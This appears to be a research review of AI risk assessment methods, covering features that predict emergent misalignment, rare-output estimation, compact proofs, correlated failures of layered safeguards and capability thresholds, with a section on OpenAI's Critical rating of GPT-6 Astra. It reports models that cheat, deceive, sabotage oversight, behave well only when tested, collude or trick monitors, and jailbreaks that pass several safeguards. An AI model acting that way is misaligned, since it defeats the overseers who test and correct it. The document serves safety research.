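The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although models trained on such mixtures still scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning. However, they trained a separate model on each mixture, and the models that scored above zero were trained on more bad data, so nobody observed the 5% models becoming misaligned later. The feature's increased activity was a sign of bad data, but a developer who rejected every model with this increase would have rejected some that passed the test.

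Better evidence comes from a model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on programming tasks. It also scored 0% on the 44 questions, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other tests showed that the model was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature reflected a real problem that the main evaluation missed. Developers could also have found this problem with a wider set of behavioural tests, which is how the researchers confirmed it.

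The feature perfectly separated the misaligned models they analysed from the aligned ones, but this is less impressive because they had used many of the same misaligned models to choose the feature. They also acknowledge that the task was fairly easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, another model could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief enough that most of the network had changed little.

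An early-warning system would also have to find problems that nobody knows about. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the first step of their search using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that rose most. Someone reading all the descriptions might have become suspicious. But the researchers still needed to know what misbehaviour to test for to find out which features affected behaviour.

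Compared with the conditions alone, the features added a common explanation for why many kinds of bad training data cause emergent misalignment, and a second way to detect and suppress it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) builds on such findings and tries to prevent it by blocking internal features. None of this provides a failure rate, however. Wang and colleagues used the toxic persona feature to predict whether a model was misaligned, but they still had to ask the model questions and count its answers to measure how often it misbehaved.

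### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Other researchers have tried to use a model's internals to estimate a probability directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this on small language models with one, two or four layers. The models received random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish word fragments, and always output the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word). The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token on these random inputs.

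The researchers picked tokens whose true probability, measured with 4.3 billion inputs, was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have produced an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They chose which inputs to sample more often by calculating how small changes to the input would affect the target token's score. This requires access to the weights but no understanding of what the network is doing.

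The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity or its output scores. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the activity just before the output into two parts and combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other input. This turns 65,536 inputs into 4.3 billion artificial cases. Suppose a token appears only when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme once in 10,000 inputs. A sample of 65,536 will contain about six or seven extreme values of each part but probably no input with both. If the parts are independent, the combinations show that the token appears about once in 100 million inputs. If extreme values tend to occur together, this estimate is too low.

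The two importance sampling methods, which searched for inputs that produce the rare output, did best. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which tried to infer the output's probability from internal activity, did worse than they did but better than ordinary sampling. The simplest method also relied on internal activity, fitting a bell curve to the difference between two scores, and was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

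Wu and Hilton nevertheless remained interested in the second approach, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the output. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code derived from the input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the code as random.

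How the methods rank also depends on how researchers score them. Wu and Hilton used a score that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate that is ten times too low gets a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while one that is ten times too high gets 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite loss. Since the methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using a formula they had fitted to known probabilities for other tokens.

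Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the true probabilities needed for this adjustment are not available in practice. They retested the methods on the same models with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The importance sampling estimates frequently fell to zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate.

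They also introduced a method that reaches a rare event in steps. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million can be reached in eight steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. At each step, the algorithm keeps the simulated patterns of internal activity that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, and varies the copies. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition performed better because it usually overestimated the probability, so a safety analyst might prefer it despite its lower accuracy.

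### Replacing samples with calculation

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a shift in its research in 2025 towards the specific goal of outperforming random sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for multilayer perceptrons, basic neural networks in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. Their method starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes the averages, variances and more complex statistics of the activity, without running any inputs through the network.

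In networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of 10 to 100. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

The method was especially good at estimating rare events. In one test, it used about as much computation as 5,695 samples and had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. The relative error of sampling is roughly

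1 / √(N · p)

where N is the number of samples and p is the probability. Getting it down to 30% for an event this rare would take about 6 million samples, more than a thousand times as many.

However, these networks were untrained, and the method relies on their weights being random. Wu and colleagues write that it has good guarantees only for random networks, and that extending it to trained ones may require information about how training changed the weights. They conjecture that, with this information, a calculation based on a network's internals can match any other way of estimating its behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's public contest to improve its estimates also concerns random networks.

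These methods are mechanistic because they follow the process from input to output. They do not produce an explanation such as "the network relies on contrast", and a random network may have no such explanation. One could therefore base a risk estimate on the mechanism even if no one understood it.

### Rare answers from chat models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used internal activity to estimate how often ordinary chat models give harmful answers. They first showed how much a single answer can hide. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models, and compared one answer to each request with 10,000 answers sampled at random. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

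| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid sampling so many answers, they made an unsafe version of each model by steering it away from refusal. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and then corrected for how much more likely it was to give them:

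P(harm) ≈ (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of the answer under the original and unsafe models. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly would take about 10,000 answers to produce one harmful one.

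The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For much rarer answers, 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check an estimate, such as the 5 in a trillion that Angell and colleagues report for one request to Phi-4.

The estimate can also be badly wrong if the unsafe model rarely gives a type of harmful answer that the original model gives. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage, and makes the unsafe version by changing the model's weights instead of steering it. Angell and colleagues mention that developers could also make an unsafe version by prompting or fine-tuning. Steering made their estimates more efficient, but they did not compare it with an unsafe model made without knowledge of internal features.

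A precise estimate for one request may also be far off for a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more dangerous. The worst rewrite of one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. Risk assessors therefore still need a large sample of requests that represents real use. They can then use the estimates for those requests to forecast the probability for the worst one, as Jones and colleagues did with elicitation probabilities.

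### Proving a limit on the failure rate

A mathematical proof can put an upper bound on a network's failure rate over a stated set of inputs. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, which is impossible when there are too many. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether understanding a network makes shorter proofs possible.

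They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network used in language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of them.

The researchers worked out how one of the networks did this. It has a single attention head, a component that sets how much weight each number in the list gets. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one and copies numbers into the output in proportion to their weight, so the network usually outputs the largest. Measurements confirmed that the other 150 networks, which started from different random seeds, worked the same way. The mechanism therefore carried over between networks, unlike the most effective jailbreak prompts in the study by Chang and colleagues.

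This knowledge let the researchers skip most of the checks. Suppose the input is 12, 50, 31, 7. They proved that the network must answer correctly on this input if it answers correctly on every related input that contains only 50, 7 and at most one of the other two numbers. Checking these simpler inputs therefore covers many longer combinations. For any part of the network that the explanation leaves out, the researchers assumed in the proof that it does whatever would cause the most errors.

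Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies. The table shows four of them, with averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Accuracy it guarantees | Computation compared with checking every input |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 1 |
| Use the network's basic structure | 95.3% | about 1 in 4 million |
| Use more of the mechanism | 70.2% | about 1 in 67 million |
| The same, without one piece of knowledge about the network | 34.9% | about 1 in 67 million |

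Understanding made proofs much shorter, but the shorter proofs guaranteed less. The last two rows show that understanding can also improve the guarantee for the same amount of computation. Adding the knowledge that some quantities inside the network barely change when certain inputs change doubled the guaranteed accuracy. Among proofs that relied on a simplified description of the attention head, the guarantee was usually better for networks that fit the description more closely. In one group of proofs, this fit accounted for about 41% of the variation between networks.

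The guarantees were still far from the actual failure rate. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows a failure rate of 4.7%, about 59 times the true rate of 0.08%. By the 3/n bound, about 64 random tests without a failure would put the rate below 4.7% with 95% confidence. Unlike a proof, random tests do not provide certainty, but they would have been better for an analyst who mainly wanted an accurate number.

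Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of small errors as the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. If an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects of equal size, in the worst case they could add up to 10,000 times the size of one effect. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 100 times the size of one effect. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can show why it does not occur. In one attempt, simplifying three parts of the network separately produced an error bound so large that the proof guaranteed practically nothing, although the actual error was small. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about the typical case, which is close to what the Alignment Research Center does for random networks.

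They also tried the method on 604 more networks that handled lists of other lengths, but all had one layer and performed the same simple task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) names two later works that use compact proofs, and presents the method mainly as a way to grade explanations. A good explanation should produce a short proof with a strong guarantee, so a weak guarantee can reveal that the explanation is incomplete. This check is useful even when the guarantee is too weak to support a claim about safety.

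### Applying these results to large models

In these experiments, more complete accounts of a mechanism came from smaller or simpler networks. Researchers found features that influence misbehaviour in GPT-4o, and used similar steering to improve estimates for much smaller chat models. But calculations have entirely replaced sampling only in random networks, and the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues cover one-layer networks that pick the largest number from a list. For large models, the practical benefits so far have come from finding something inside the model that affects its behaviour, without fully explaining the process.

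Large models also receive inputs, such as requests to a chatbot, whose probabilities nobody can give with a formula. By contrast, Wu and Hilton could state the exact probability of each string of hexadecimal characters, and Gross and colleagues gave every list of numbers the same probability. Wu and colleagues list inputs known only through examples as an open problem for their method. Even with a perfect calculation of P(F | C), analysts would have to estimate the exposure P(C) from records of use.

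The strongest reason to continue this work is that some failures may never appear in a test. Wu and Hilton consider a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly once it is in use. They suggest defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real situation at least a small probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* also proposes training a model until this estimate is acceptably small. The estimate would have to stay accurate even when training rewards the model for making it small.

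It would help to test directly whether knowledge of a model's internals improves risk assessment for large models. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. Two teams could make such forecasts with the same budget and the same sample of past conversations, but with only one team having access to the model's internals. If that team's forecasts were closer to the rates observed later, across several models and kinds of misbehaviour, the difference would show how much the access improved accuracy. None of the experiments on emergent misalignment, rare outputs or compact proofs made this comparison.

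## Safeguards that fail under the same conditions

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. A company might train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its answers with a filter, and have a second model watch for misuse. Engineers call this strategy defence in depth. Dung and Mai explain it with the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each layer of protection is a slice whose holes are the conditions under which that layer fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

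Dung and Mai compare one safeguard that fails with probability 0.01 with a set of ten that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the ten fail independently, the probability of harm is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all ten fail together, it is 0.1, ten times the probability with the single safeguard. Real safeguards fall somewhere between these cases, and their individual failure rates are not enough to determine where.

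### From one condition to a joint failure rate

A conditional specification can supply the missing information. Suppose a condition C holds 10% of the time. While it holds, each of two safeguards fails with probability 0.91, and otherwise each fails with probability 0.01. Each safeguard's overall failure rate is

0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1

If the safeguards fail independently once we know whether C holds, the probability that both fail is

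0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0828 + 0.0001 = 0.0829

An analyst who knew only the overall rates and assumed independence would have calculated a joint failure rate of 0.1², or 1%, instead of 8.3%. Ten such safeguards would all fail at once 3.9% of the time. The calculation doesn't include the mechanism of failure, but it shows that the joint failure rate for two safeguards drops to 0.01% if the operator can keep the system out of condition C.

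The same numbers support Dung and Mai's advice to prioritize techniques that fail under different conditions from the existing ones, even if they fail more often. A third safeguard like the first two would lower the joint failure rate only from 8.3% to 7.5%. One that fails half the time, independently of C and the other two safeguards, would lower it to 4.1%.

The assumption that the safeguards fail independently, given whether C holds, needs its own justification. Within C it makes little difference, because two safeguards that each fail 91% of the time must fail together at least 82% of the time. Without the assumption, the overall joint rate would still be between 8.2% and 10%. But outside C, where the calculation gives 1 in 10,000, the true joint rate could be as high as 1 in 100. An operator who avoids C and relies on the calculated rate could therefore underestimate the risk of joint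 failure by a factor of 100.

Knowing why safeguards fail can help an analyst estimate how often they fail together. Suppose that on unlit roads half of the pedestrians wear dark coats and half are walking, and that clothing and movement are unrelated. Two detectors each miss half of the pedestrians. If both rely on contrast and miss everyone in a dark coat, they miss the same half. If one relies on contrast and motion blur makes the other miss everyone who is walking, the only people both miss are the quarter who are walking in dark coats. Each detector's failure rate on unlit roads is the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot work out the joint rate from those rates alone.

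Testers could instead run both detectors on the same recordings and count the joint misses, again without specifying a mechanism. This works as long as joint misses are common enough to count. By the 3/n bound, showing that they are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without one. Checking the figure of one in ten billion for ten safeguards is infeasible. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

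Testing the safeguards in pairs can miss a condition that makes all of them fail. Suppose each of ten safeguards fails 10% of the time, independently of the others except under a condition that occurs once in a million times and makes them all fail. Any two will fail together 1.0001% of the time instead of 1%, a difference too small for ordinary tests to detect. But all ten will fail together about once in a million times, which is 10,000 times as often as if they were fully independent.

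To rule out a condition that would make several safeguards fail together, analysts have to argue from what they know about the safeguards, such as that they use separate sensors or were trained on different data. This knowledge is causal because it concerns what could affect more than one safeguard at once. Analysts can have it without knowing much about the mechanism. For example, they can know that two detectors share a camera without knowing what either network computes.

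### Experiments with independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on the output. Engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically why separate work does not make failures independent.

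They imagined a large population of programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these programs that would fail on it. If a developer picks two programs at random, both will fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur in use, gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

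Assuming independence gives only the first term. The second is positive unless θ is the same for practically every input, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. Some inputs are harder than others, and the hard ones make separately written programs fail together.

They compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not 0.25, even though neither coin affects the other. The two safeguards above follow the same pattern with more extreme numbers. Their θ is 0.91 for a tenth of inputs and 0.01 for the rest, so its average is 0.1 and its variance is 0.0729. The probability that both fail is therefore 0.1² + 0.0729 = 0.0829, as before.

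Variation in θ can make redundancy much less effective. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the others causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails twice in 10,000 runs on average. To get below one failure in a billion with a majority vote, an engineer who assumed independence would use five programs, but would need seventeen. Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60% of the possible programs fail on some input, a randomly chosen program has a 60% chance of failing on it, and a majority vote among three has a 65% chance.

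The model treats failures on a given input as independent because it assumes someone picks the programs at random. This assumption about how the programs came to exist would be hard to defend for safeguards that one company builds around the same language model, since a choice made early in training could affect all of them.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the task with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already been through millions of tests.

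Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if the failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that repeated the calculation. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Having programmers at two different universities did not help, since in the preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both.

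Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that programs fail independently without examining the faults behind the failures. They wrote that from an operational viewpoint "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input", only that they do. This is the simplest argument for conditional specifications, and it is correct for calculating the reliability of a vote among programs.

They then examined the faults, and the details give another reason to distinguish conditions from mechanisms. Four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. Other programmers forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in either of two orders.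 This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. So when programs share a mistake, the resulting failures can hardly overlap or overlap as much as possible, depending on the rest of each program.

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a mechanism. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that apparently different errors caused correlated failures because certain special cases were difficult for several parts of the solution. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, which analyses 20 redundant programs from another experiment, attributes joint failures to both related and unrelated errors. An analyst who checked only whether two safeguards share a mechanism would therefore miss some joint failures and predict others that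 rarely occur.

Knight and Leveson studied one small program written by students and cautioned that the result might not apply to other programs. They concluded that redundancy may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. A later review, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity*, similarly reports clear evidence that using several different versions improves reliability somewhat, but adds that it is hard to assess how much the versions depend on one another.

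### Common modes and common causes

Dung and Mai call the problem "shared failure modes", which is confusing because engineers use two similar terms for different things. Electropedia's *common mode failures* (2024) defines the term as failures of different items with the same failure mode, possibly from different causes. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) covers failures of several items that result from a single cause and would otherwise be considered independent.

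If one detector misses a person because the road is dark and another misses a person because its lens is muddy, the failures have a common mode but different causes. Darkness can also be the common cause of failures with different modes, if it makes one detector miss a person and another mistake a shadow for a person.

Not everyone keeps to this distinction. Electropedia's 2014 entry for *common mode failure*, taken from the International Atomic Energy Agency, requires both the same mode and a single cause. *On the definition of common-cause failures* reports that these failures contribute heavily to the risk of nuclear power plants, but that "common-cause failure" has no standard definition.

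Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition, so their "shared failure modes" are shared failure conditions, which are closer to common causes than to common modes. In their example, early deception could make two techniques fail in different ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could fail because the system behaves well only while people are rating it. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity, could fail because the system learns to trick the method.

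A shared condition does not have to be a cause, though. If drivers use headlights only in the dark, an analyst could use "headlights on" as condition C and still get a reasonable estimate of how often two detectors fail together.

How safeguards fail matters when a system compares their outputs. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Simultaneous failures would be dangerous there only if both programs gave the same wrong answer.

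### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai applied the idea to alignment techniques by asking whether each of seven techniques is vulnerable to each of seven conditions. Besides the techniques already described, they considered weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers train a capable model on the answers of a weaker supervisor and hope that it will do better than the supervisor. Their verdicts were:

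| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Feedback from AI | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
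| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, feedback from AI and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheapest techniques to use and have almost the same vulnerabilities. The last two have identical vulnerabilities, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this to the training process that the three share, and conclude that relying on them alone is very risky. Debate and representation engineering share only one vulnerability, dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. They also suggest that publicly funded projects could develop Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because private companies are unlikely to accept the loss of performance that these techniques involve.

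Some of these conclusions depend on verdicts that the paper contradicts elsewhere. The text and the table disagree about whether iterated amplification is vulnerable to deception and collusion. The discussion supports the text on deception, since it names debate and Scientist AI as the only exceptions. Dung and Mai call iterated amplification promising partly because it is one of the two techniques with the fewest vulnerabilities, but if the text is right on both, it has four instead of two and is no longer one of them. For Scientist AI, the table marks capability growth as unclear, but the text calls it a failure mode.

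Even a consistent table would leave out exposure and how strongly the failures are correlated. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is non-negligible, so two techniques that each fail 91% of the time under a condition get the same marks as two that each fail 10% of the time. If the condition holds a tenth of the time and failures are independent when it does, it adds 8.3 percentage points to the joint failure rate in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

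Two techniques can also have a "yes" in the same column but fail under different circumstances. In the column for capability growth, RLHF and debate have a "yes" because they fail when AI systems become too capable for people to judge what they do. Feedback from AI and weak-to-strong generalisation have one because they fail when capabilities jump so far between generations that the older system cannot supervise the newer one. If capabilities grew steadily to a very high level, RLHF could fail while feedback from AI kept working. If they jumped to a level that people could still judge, the opposite could happen. If the column were split into "extreme" and "sudden", the two pairs would no longer share a "yes".

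"Dangerous generalisation" is broader still. Six techniques are vulnerable to it, but one might generalise badly in long conversations and another in unfamiliar languages, and those two would rarely fail together. The condition's wording is nearly circular, so it applies to almost every technique that involves training, which inflates the apparent overlap.

Joint failure matters only for safeguards that developers can use together. Dung and Mai point out that RLHF, feedback from AI, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering fit easily into current training. Debate and iterated amplification rest on the assumption that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and nobody knows whether Scientist AI could be combined with the others. A technique that developers refuse to adopt because of the safety tax provides no protection.

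The table is still useful as a list of places to look for joint failures, and it gives a reason not to assume that many similar techniques provide much protection. Turning it into an estimate would require knowing how often each condition arises and how often each technique fails under it, along with evidence about whether the techniques fail independently under that condition. Nobody has such figures for most of these conditions.

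### Correlated failures among AI systems

Researchers have measured correlated failures in some simpler cases. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 language models with five software tools that let models write and test code, and had each combination write the interceptor program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests.

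On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using a different tool helped little. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%).

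The most common mistake was in calculating the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle can be enormous, although a much smaller one would contain them. An engineer who knows this can add test cases with nearly aligned points or explain the difference in the specification. From the joint failure count alone, the engineer would have learned that the programs needed more diversity, but not how to get it. Changing the tool or the language had not been enough.

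Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and that 68% of groups had no failures. However, more than half of the failures behind the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two members of a group can usually outvote it. Most of the groups without failures also contained at least two programs that never failed individually, so the majority was always correct. In the worst groups, a majority shared a mistake and the vote was wrong 419 times. Voting therefore protected well against one unusually bad program but hardly at all against the mistake that many programs shared.

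The jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues is closer to the safeguards around a language model. Failure rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.779 even between models that shared neither a pretraining run nor pretraining data. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ varies a great deal between prompts. If a developer used one of these models to back up another, the prompts that got past the first would therefore be disproportionately likely to get past the second. All of the models had the same safety training, which may explain part of the correlation, and models from different companies might have less in common.

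Both experiments compared safeguards or programs of the same kind. Defence in depth usually combines different kinds, such as a model trained to refuse and a separate filter on its answers. Developers could measure how often these fail together by testing both on the same requests and recording each result, including whether the filter would have blocked the answers that the model refused to give. They would have to repeat the measurement with prompts from attackers, who will keep changing a prompt that gets past the first safeguard until it also gets past the second.

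## Capability thresholds and harm pathways in frontier AI risk assessment

Developers of the most capable AI models have to decide how many safeguards a model needs without waiting for it to cause a disaster. Several use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer's duties change. A threshold is a conditional specification, meaning that if a model can do a certain thing, the developer treats the risk as too high without extra protection. Developers usually choose that ability based on a harm pathway, a sequence of steps by which it would lead to a stated harm.

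### Thresholds and the pathways behind them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

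OpenAI sets a threshold for a capability only if it can "identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" and measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm. Once the threshold is set, testers can apply it without considering the pathway. The drawback is that a harm nobody can trace in advance gets no threshold. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a second list of capabilities that it studies without setting thresholds, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards.

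Some of the thresholds are themselves causal claims. A model is High in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This is a difference-making claim. It holds if

P(novice succeeds | do(model)) − P(novice succeeds | do(2021 tools))

is large enough to matter. A good score on biology questions does not establish this, because novices may fail at the laboratory work whatever the model tells them. A direct test would assign novices at random to work with or without the model on a harmless task of similar difficulty.

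The Critical threshold for self-improvement has an early and a late version. The early version is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The late version is AI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. Three or more generations might be produced before anyone could confirm this, so the late version gives little warning of the acceleration.

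*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, criticises the High threshold for cybersecurity for requiring "automating" attacks, since models might greatly help human attackers before the models can carry out attacks alone. The actual wording is slightly broader, since a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by automating" them. But both examples that follow involve automation, so a tester could easily overlook a model that makes human attackers ten times faster.

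Other developers also derive thresholds from pathways. For the first versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then set each "Critical Capability Level" at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied required safeguards to capability thresholds and required Anthropic to map the threats behind each threshold, including the likely attackers, their routes, and the missing ability that held them back.

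Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, a provider first has to develop scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies and model the pathways by which the risk could materialise. The Code also asks providers to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, which serve as thresholds.

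In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with the Code and Californian law. The framework's definition of cyber risk includes ways the harm could come about, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", but the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers only to what the model can do.

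### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. This reverses the usual burden of proof. If a developer waited for proof that a model had a dangerous capability before acting, the model would go without extra protection during testing. OpenAI instead paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

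Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Some work on Astra continued under the new controls. Whether this was consistent with the framework depends on whether those controls met a Critical standard, which the framework had left for OpenAI to define later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) still described the evidence as preliminary and announced that the company would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that Astra met the threshold, still using essentially the 2025 definition.

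Nearly all the evidence for this conclusion concerned the condition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. The company therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days during the test.

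OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a browser and the core of an operating system to attack. They supervised it but contributed no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of the browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

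An outside company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The successful attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

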